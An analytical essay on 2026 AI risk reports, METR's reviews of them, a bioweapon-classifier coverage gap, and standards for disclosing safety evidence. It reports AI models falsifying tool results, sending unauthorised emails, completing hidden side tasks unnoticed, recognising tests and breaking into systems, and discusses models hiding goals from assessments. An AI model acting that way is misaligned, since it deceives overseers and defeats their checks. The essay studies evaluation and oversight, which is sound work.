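In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated sabotage and known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" risk, automated research as "very low" risk, and novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

The sabotage rating depended on four claims about Claude Opus 4.6:

1. Anthropic's training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals.
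2. An alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from the assessment.
4. Limits on its ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans made ambitious harm very difficult.

Some of the support came from tests, in which Opus 4.6's overall rate of misaligned behaviour appeared comparable to that of the best recent models, though this does not put an upper bound on the rate. The assessment also found specific failures, such as unauthorised emails and falsified tool results. Anthropic judged that eagerness to complete tasks explained these failures better than a hidden goal did, but the measured rates alone do not establish which explanation is right. It ruled out dangerous coherent goals with "high but not perfect confidence".

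One figure in the report is closer to an opinion than a measurement. Anthropic's researchers had an intuition that their training tasks were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power. To check, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the code for each training environment and asked it to score the danger from 0 to 100. Every environment it managed to score got 18 or less. The score is not a probability or a harm rate, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how a dangerous environment would score. Anthropic could find out by having the model also score some environments designed to reward power-seeking.

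Anthropic also relied on experience with earlier models. People had used Opus 4.5 and its predecessors so widely that Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs if any of them had been pursuing dangerous goals, and it considered Opus 4.6 similar to Opus 4.5.

Anthropic was less confident about misbehaviour that appears only in certain situations, because finding it depends on which situations the testers try. Vending-Bench 2, which was not designed to assess alignment, had revealed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic had not expected from its main assessment. The company therefore assumed that other rare kinds of misbehaviour might remain undiscovered, and relied on its safeguards to contain them.

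### METR's March review

The same four claims form the core of Anthropic's separate *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, and agreed both times that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, gives each claim separate grades for the rigour of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and METR's agreement. METR agreed with the overall rating but found significant issues in the reasoning behind it. It also agreed with three of the four main claims, but was "Uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was unable to hide misaligned goals.

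An assessment that finds nothing is less reassuring if the model could have hidden the problem. Suppose an assessor sees a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment would detect such goals 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.3%. If it would detect them only half the time because the model can hide them, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2.6%.

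METR doubted the assessment partly because of evaluation awareness, and partly because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour and so might have missed other problems. METR also objected that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count against its claims. The main evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR did not trust to detect worrying new abilities.

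Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It then told METR in private correspondence that the experiment behind this result had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

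METR was also more confident in the rating partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic displays of new ability. This is fairly good evidence about what the model can do, since some of its many users would probably have noticed if it were far more capable than the tests indicated. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, which might be rare, hidden or still to come.

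### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting the argument

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research and development in the February *Risk Report*, where Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe as very low (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the rating but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

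METR mainly criticised another use of the staff survey. It thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

If ten randomly chosen staff answer and none thinks the model could replace a researcher, the 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who think so is 26%. With nine answers, it is 28%, so the miscount would make little difference in this example. Either way, a survey this small leaves a lot of uncertainty, and even a large one would measure what staff believe rather than what the model can do. METR also pointed out that a model could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely, which Anthropic's argument had overlooked.

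METR accepted the rating because of evidence from outside the report. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not carry out research and development in key fields, and there had been no public reports of it automating any of those fields.

These two positions are compatible because an argument's adequacy depends on what it contains, and a reviewer may have other evidence that makes its conclusion probable. Suppose a reviewer gives an 80% probability to the claim that a model cannot automate research. A survey result that is 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the probability to 83%. An outside test result that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true then raises it to 99%. The reviewer now has good reason to believe the claim, but very little of that reason comes from the survey.

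A weak argument can lead to mistakes about later models even if its conclusion is true now. If staff would give much the same answers about a model that could automate research, the survey would falsely reassure Anthropic about that model. METR's outside evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so it could not have informed the decision to release it.

Reviewers may also have more evidence than the public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied an internal review, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and the survey questions with details of how it had followed up with participants. Readers can therefore learn something from METR's agreement that they could not work out from the public report.

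### Why the rating rose in August 2026

In April, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it raised the misalignment rating to "low".

The August report divides misalignment into known kinds, unknown severe kinds that appear in many situations, and unknown severe kinds that appear only in some. For each kind:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

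In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) accepts this formula as true by definition but questions whether anyone can measure its terms. Anthropic mostly describes them in words, for example calling unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and the harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Anthropic supports its conclusion that such misalignment is "very unlikely" with four claims, each weaker than the conclusion. It considers the misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and separately "unlikely" based on the alignment assessment. Based on experiments with deliberately bad training, it considers the misalignment "somewhat unlikely". It also thinks it "somewhat unlikely" that its actual training produced the problem.

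Several weaker reasons can support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. But much of Anthropic's evidence depends on the assumption that models lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to misbehave without leaving signs for overseers to find. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false.

The technology news site The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". Anthropic chose the higher rating, "low", because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain, not because of the eight main claims.

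Anthropic could reasonably raise the rating without changing its arguments or the figures in them. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if an argument is sound and 5% if it is not. Someone who is 99% sure of the argument should put the overall risk at about 0.15%. If an unexpected incident reduces that confidence to 95%, their estimate should more than double, to about 0.35%.

The incidents gave Anthropic a specific reason to doubt its ability to notice misconduct. As thezvi points out, Anthropic found the first three break-ins by Claude models only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search retrospectively.

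The later search of 481 million transcripts gave some reassurance because Anthropic found all four known incidents again. This result supports a detection rate of at least 47%, with 95% confidence. Even this bound assumes that any undiscovered incidents would be as easy to find as the known ones.

Anthropic had a Claude model review the draft report with access to internal documents. According to The Next Web, the model found that the decision to raise the risk level "was genuinely contested inside the company". The model also criticised Anthropic for relying on a mechanism that had repeatedly failed to keep tests out of the training data.

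Anthropic also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". As thezvi points out, the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts. If both ratings use the same scale, the overall rating could not have been "very low", whatever the incidents had shown.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The measures that still showed an improvement gave different impressions of its size. According to thezvi, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

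Changing a threshold can also change a finding. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A reader who saw only "threshold not met" would not know that the models might have met the old one.

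### Classifiers that did not run

In the same report, Anthropic disclosed a failure in its safeguards. It uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access without these checks and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without screening that could stop even attackers with limited resources.

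The cause was a flag intended only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging.

Sampling the model's outputs through the ordinary product would not have revealed the gap. If testers had sent ten million dangerous requests through the product and the classifiers had blocked them all, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.3 in a million. That bound would have been correct for the product, but the classifiers would still have blocked nothing on the contractor platforms. Random samples from the monitoring logs would not have revealed the gap either, because the affected traffic was not in the logs.

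Anthropic's February report, published while the gap was still open, listed classifiers among the company's protections, along with bug bounties to test them and manual vetting of users exempt from them. Bug bounties show how well classifiers work where they run, but can't show whether they cover every route to the model. Anthropic now acknowledges that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Engineers could have checked coverage by setting the classifiers to block a harmless phrase, listing every route to the model, and sending the phrase through each one.

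Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every human message from the affected period. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

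The random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts is less reassuring than the rest of the search. If the sample came from the 378 flagged transcripts, finding no misuse in it is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with misuse in up to 34 of the 378. Red-teaming would also have been good cover for an attacker, and Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have been hired by a vendor to do it.

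An outside tip in April 2026 revealed another weakness on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview with no classifiers to block biological content.

After finding the classifier gap, Anthropic revised its February risk assessment, rating the risk its models had posed that month as "low". It also concluded that similar problems were more likely to exist. That inference is sensible because a gap that lasts eleven months is evidence about how thoroughly a company checks its safeguards, even after the gap is fixed.

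### Reviews of the August report

METR has since reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

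Anthropic provided much more information for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

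An early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low, so a developer can correctly judge that the risk is low and still miss the warning. Disagreements about whether a warning has been missed are hard to settle by measurement. In August, Anthropic said that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Checking that claim requires estimating how quickly the same staff would have worked without Claude, which nobody can observe directly.

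### How OpenAI's practice compares

OpenAI has also acted on uncertainty, though in a release decision rather than a rating. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Under this approach, a developer can take precautions without first establishing that a model is dangerous.

OpenAI has also published numerical forecasts that later data can contradict, such as the predicted harm rates it registered before releasing GPT-5.4. Anthropic's verbal ratings are harder to test this way, but they concern catastrophes, while OpenAI's forecasts cover misbehaviour that is common enough to count.

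For the pilot report, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions the review would depend on. METR had used a similar checklist when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5. A checklist could reveal a gap like the one on the contractor platforms only if it included a question about which traffic the classifiers covered.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training. Bowman and colleagues had avoided the term "safety case" for their pilot because it might imply that they had achieved a level of risk fixed in advance, when they were only describing the existing level. If a developer sets a risk limit before training, the safety case fails when the evidence does not show that the risk is below that limit. A risk report has no such limit, so the developer can respond to the same evidence by changing the stated risk from "very low" to "low".

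A safety case for training also has to start before the finished model exists. Developers cannot yet sample its outputs, so their initial confidence has to come from earlier models and judgement about the training process.

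## What a safety report must disclose for its claims to be checked

METR could accept Anthropic's rating for automated research only because it had evidence from outside the report. Most readers have only the report. To check a claim, they need enough detail to repeat the inference from evidence to conclusion, and they need to know what would make the conclusion wrong.

### What readers need to check a count

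Two proposals cover most of what a developer should disclose about a count. Kaur offers a template of 22 fields for a developer to complete for each category of harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard measures how fully a developer reports a test, not how good the test was.

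The table combines the two proposals with points from earlier sections.

| What the report should state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The unit: response, prompt, conversation or task | A rate per prompt can be several times the rate per response |
| Exact numbers of failures and trials, in that unit | "Under 1%" has a 95% upper bound of 2.9% if it means 0 in 101, but 0.95% if it means 900 in 100,000 |
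| How the testers obtained the inputs | The bound covers only inputs from the same source |
| Model version, settings and active safeguards | A model can behave very differently once someone gets past its safeguards |
| The rule for harm, with an example | A stricter rule gives a different count |
| How many known harmful outputs the grader caught | The grader may have missed others |
| Groups of similar prompts, and answers per prompt | Correlated trials carry less information |
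| The interval, its confidence level, and whether it is one-sided | 520 clean prompts give a bound of 0.57% or 0.71%, depending on the convention |
| Earlier runs of the same test, and versions tried | The developer may have released whichever version passed |
| The linking assumption and the evidence for it | Without it, the result does not apply to real use |

Neither proposal covers everything in the table. Kaur's template has no field for the model version, its settings or the grader's error rate. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the exact model version, the active safeguards and any comparison between an automated grader and human graders, but their summary checklist has no item on dependence between test questions.

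Kaur's template covers dependence, but its formula for the effective sample size uses the number of answers per prompt. If a benchmark worded each of 52 requests ten ways and collected one answer per wording, the formula would give an effective sample size of 520, as if the rewordings were unrelated. The template needs a separate field for the size of each family of similar prompts.

Kaur lets developers estimate the correlation from the run or give an upper limit. But if every answer was harmless, the run contains no information about whether failures cluster. The developer then has to use a figure from an earlier model that did fail, and should say so.

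Kaur's statement that the template requires only data that laboratories already have is true of the counts. Other fields require estimates of how often the test would catch a model known to be unsafe, how often it would wrongly flag a safe one, and how far the prompts differ from each kind of real use. Kaur acknowledges that the rate of false alarms is especially hard to estimate. A developer could fill in the counts today and mark the other fields "unknown", which would itself be useful to a reader.

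Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving these out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as AISI, and publishing a statement from that body.

### Claims that a clean run permits

Kaur also sets out which claims a developer can make when a given number of trials produces no harm. The table gives the number of independent trials needed for each harm rate that might concern the developer.

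| Claim after a clean run | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds on this rate, against half of it, have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

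A test run with no failures, whatever its size, also supports an upper bound on the failure rate. If 520 prompts produce no failures, a developer worried about a failure rate of 1% can claim that the odds of that rate have fallen more than tenfold. For a rate of 0.1%, the odds have not even halved, so the developer should report only the upper bound of one in 174.

A report that claims a "tenfold shift towards safety" has to state the two rates of harmful output it compares. The shift is in the odds that the model has the lower rate rather than the higher one, and readers can easily mistake it for a tenfold drop in harmful outputs. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a model at the lower rate would still produce about 5,000 harmful outputs in a million responses. The number of trials needed also depends on the lower rate. A tenfold shift takes 458 trials without a harmful output when 1% is compared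 with 0.5%, but 255 when it is compared with 0.1%.

### From the Claude 2 card to newer disclosures

A safety report can give exact counts and still leave the rate of harmful responses unknown, as Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 does. It reports four flagged prompts out of 328, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so those four could represent anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses. For one of the four, the problem appeared in about half of the responses, presumably two or three out of five. That narrows the total to between 5 and 18, or 0.30% to 1.1% of the 1,640 responses.

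Anthropic could have removed the uncertainty by reporting the number of harmful responses to each of the four flagged prompts. If these counts had been 3, 1, 1 and 2, the rate per response would have been 7 in 1,640, or 0.43%. Readers could also have seen how strongly responses to the same prompt resembled each other.

The rate per response is the right one for someone who asks once and reads the answer. The rate per prompt is better for someone who keeps pressing "regenerate" until the model complies, as long as the report specifies that it means "within five attempts". Some newer reports specify this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of eight developers, mentions "pass@5" results, where a model passes a task if at least one of five attempts succeeds.

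Kaur reviewed nine disclosures published between 2023 and May 2025, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in all nine included both the exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the disclosures described the dependence between trials. All nine predate the STREAM standard. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately, so readers cannot yet check how Kaur scored each disclosure.

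Developers may now publish the same results in more than one place. In an online summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in 2026, Anthropic presents selected safety evaluations and refers readers to the system card for the complete published results. The card is therefore the better source for checking a count.

OpenAI's study of replayed conversations shows that a developer can report counts well. It gives rates per 100,000 replies, describes which traffic it left out, and compares forecasts registered in advance with the actual rates. But it is a research paper, whereas a release decision usually comes with a system card. Finding out whether system cards now report counts equally well would take a new audit of the 2026 cards.

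### What readers need to check a judgement

A reader can't recalculate a judgement, but can find out how much weight it deserves. A report that relies on one should state:

- the exact claim, including the kind of harm, its size and the period covered
- who judged it, and what they know about the subject
- whether they work for the developer, own shares in it or built the safeguard in question
- what evidence they saw, including anything the public can't see, and how long they had to study it
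- whether they gave their estimates privately or agreed on a rating in a meeting
- the range of their estimates, as well as the middle one
- the reasons given by anyone who disagreed
- how accurate the same people have been on questions with known answers
- what findings would change the rating, and whether the developer wrote these down before seeing the results

McCaslin and colleagues ask for several of these items in their standard, including notable disagreements, the results that would have falsified the conclusion, and the time staff had to interpret the tests before release. They also ask for predictions about how models will perform in the near future, which readers can score later even when the main claim concerns a catastrophe that may never happen.

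Developers will probably be least willing to disclose dissent among their staff. Readers know that staff disagreed about Anthropic's August rating because a Claude model reviewed the draft and reported the disagreement, but they don't know whether one person objected or half the team did. A developer could publish the number of people who favoured each rating without naming them. Staff may speak less freely if their doubts will appear in print, but anonymous counts and short summaries of the reasons would reduce that risk.

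### How readers interpret "very low"

Verbal ratings mean different things to different people, including those who write them. A 1951 US intelligence estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

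Readers may not interpret a probability term as it is officially defined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood sentences containing such terms. People gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers were closer to the official meanings when the sentences included the numerical range beside the words.

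The position of the range matters too. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the US intelligence community's standard terms. Their interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time without any guidance and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Putting the ranges in a separate table that readers could open, or in a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, brought no substantial improvement. A developer should therefore print the range every time it uses the phrase, not only in a glossary.

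The two official scales also define "very unlikely" differently. In the US intelligence standard, it means 5% to 20%. When Anthropic describes unknown severe pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", one reader may take that to mean 1% and another 15%, and both could cite an official definition.

Neither scale works for catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term covers everything from 0% to 1%, so it does not distinguish one in 200 from one in ten million. A scale for risk reports would need several categories below 1%, perhaps one for each power of ten. The developer would also have to name the event, because a percentage makes sense only as the probability of a defined event. "The risk is very low" may mean that harm is improbable, that it would be small, or some mixture of the two.

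A range such as "0.01% to 1%" shows how imprecise an expert's judgement is, which "very low" does not. This answers the objection, which some experts may raise, that numbers make a guess look precise. The range also allows other people to disagree with the judgement clearly, though it doesn't make the judgement more accurate.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. Following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

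A company that signs the Code must send a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the market. Among other things, the report has to include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins used
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
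- uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the methods of testing and scoring
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

These duties cover much of both disclosure lists. Stating the conditions under which the justification would fail is close to stating what would change the rating, and the assumptions about use are part of the linking assumption.

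The Code leaves much more choice about how to express the risk. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but Measure 3.4 allows qualitative estimates. Its examples include a score of "moderate", a combination of "unlikely" and "high" impact, and a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damages in euros. A company can therefore use a word that readers will interpret in different ways instead of a figure they can test. Neither Measure 3.4 nor the documentation rules in Measure 7.3 sets a minimum sample size, a confidence level or a procedure for collecting experts' estimates.

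Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, so a company could measure a capability carefully and still rely entirely on judgement to estimate the chance that someone uses it to cause harm. The safety margin must allow for uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This gives regulators a reason to ask about calibration, but the measure doesn't specify how much wider the margin should be for a company with a poor record.

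Five random samples let a regulator see what a test looks like, but they are too few to check the grading. If the grader mislabelled one output in ten, five samples would include a mislabelled one only 41% of the time. The regulator would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one, or 299 if the error rate were one in 100. This weakness matters only if the AI Office doesn't use its power to ask for more samples.

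According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or reasonable efforts to secure evaluators fail. METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based on the Code, includes standards for reproducibility, internal validity (whether the test result is sound) and external validity (whether the result holds outside the test, which is the linking assumption).

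The Model Report goes to the AI Office, so these duties do not by themselves let the public check a claim. Checking depends largely on whether the Office has enough experts to read the reports closely. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting supported expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

### What California requires

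California relies more on publication. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers of large frontier models must publish a framework describing how they govern and reduce risks, disclose more about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) adds that large developers must update the framework every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state.

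A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that the final law does not require the third-party audits that earlier proposals would have required. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An honest rating of risk as "very low" could well fall within that exemption even if its support is weak.

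The law lets developers choose their own thresholds and evidence. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the Californian and the European rules, OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that would suggest a model has reached a higher risk tier. It treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a minimum, since better techniques may reveal more. But the final decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outsider who knew the preset scores could check whether a model had exceeded them, but would need most of the second disclosure list to check the holistic judgement.

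### Rewriting two claims

Consider an invented developer that writes:

> Our model produced no harmful output in 520 tests, so we are 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of users will encounter harm.

This sentence treats flagged outputs as all harmful outputs, responses as users, and test prompts as real use. It also presents a confidence level as a degree of belief. Suppose the prompts were 52 requests from the developer's red team, each worded ten ways. A version that claims only what the test supports would be:

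> We gave version 2.1 of the model 52 red-team requests in ten wordings each, and drew one response to each of the 520 prompts at the default settings with all safeguards on. Our automated grader flagged none of the responses. We assume a correlation of 0.1 between wordings of the same request, based on an earlier model, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.82% on the rate of flagged responses to prompts of this kind. The grader caught 40 of 50 known harmful responses in a separate check, so the rate of harmful responses may be higher. We have not measured the rate in ordinary use.

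The same developer also writes:

> We are confident that the risk of sabotage is very low.

If this came from an informal meeting, rewriting it cannot supply the estimates that nobody recorded. The developer could write:

> Eight members of our safety team, all of whom own shares in the company, spent three days reading the test results, then met to discuss them. They agreed there is a "very low" chance that this model will commit sabotage causing more than $1 billion in damage in its first year of use. Two initially preferred "low" because the model may have recognised the tests. We did not collect individual probabilities, and we do not know how accurate the team's past ratings were. We will reconsider the rating if monitoring finds any attempt by the model to disable oversight.

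If the eight participants had written down their probabilities before the meeting, the developer could replace "very low" with a median and a range. Probabilities collected afterwards would be less informative, because people who know the agreed rating may choose figures that fit it.
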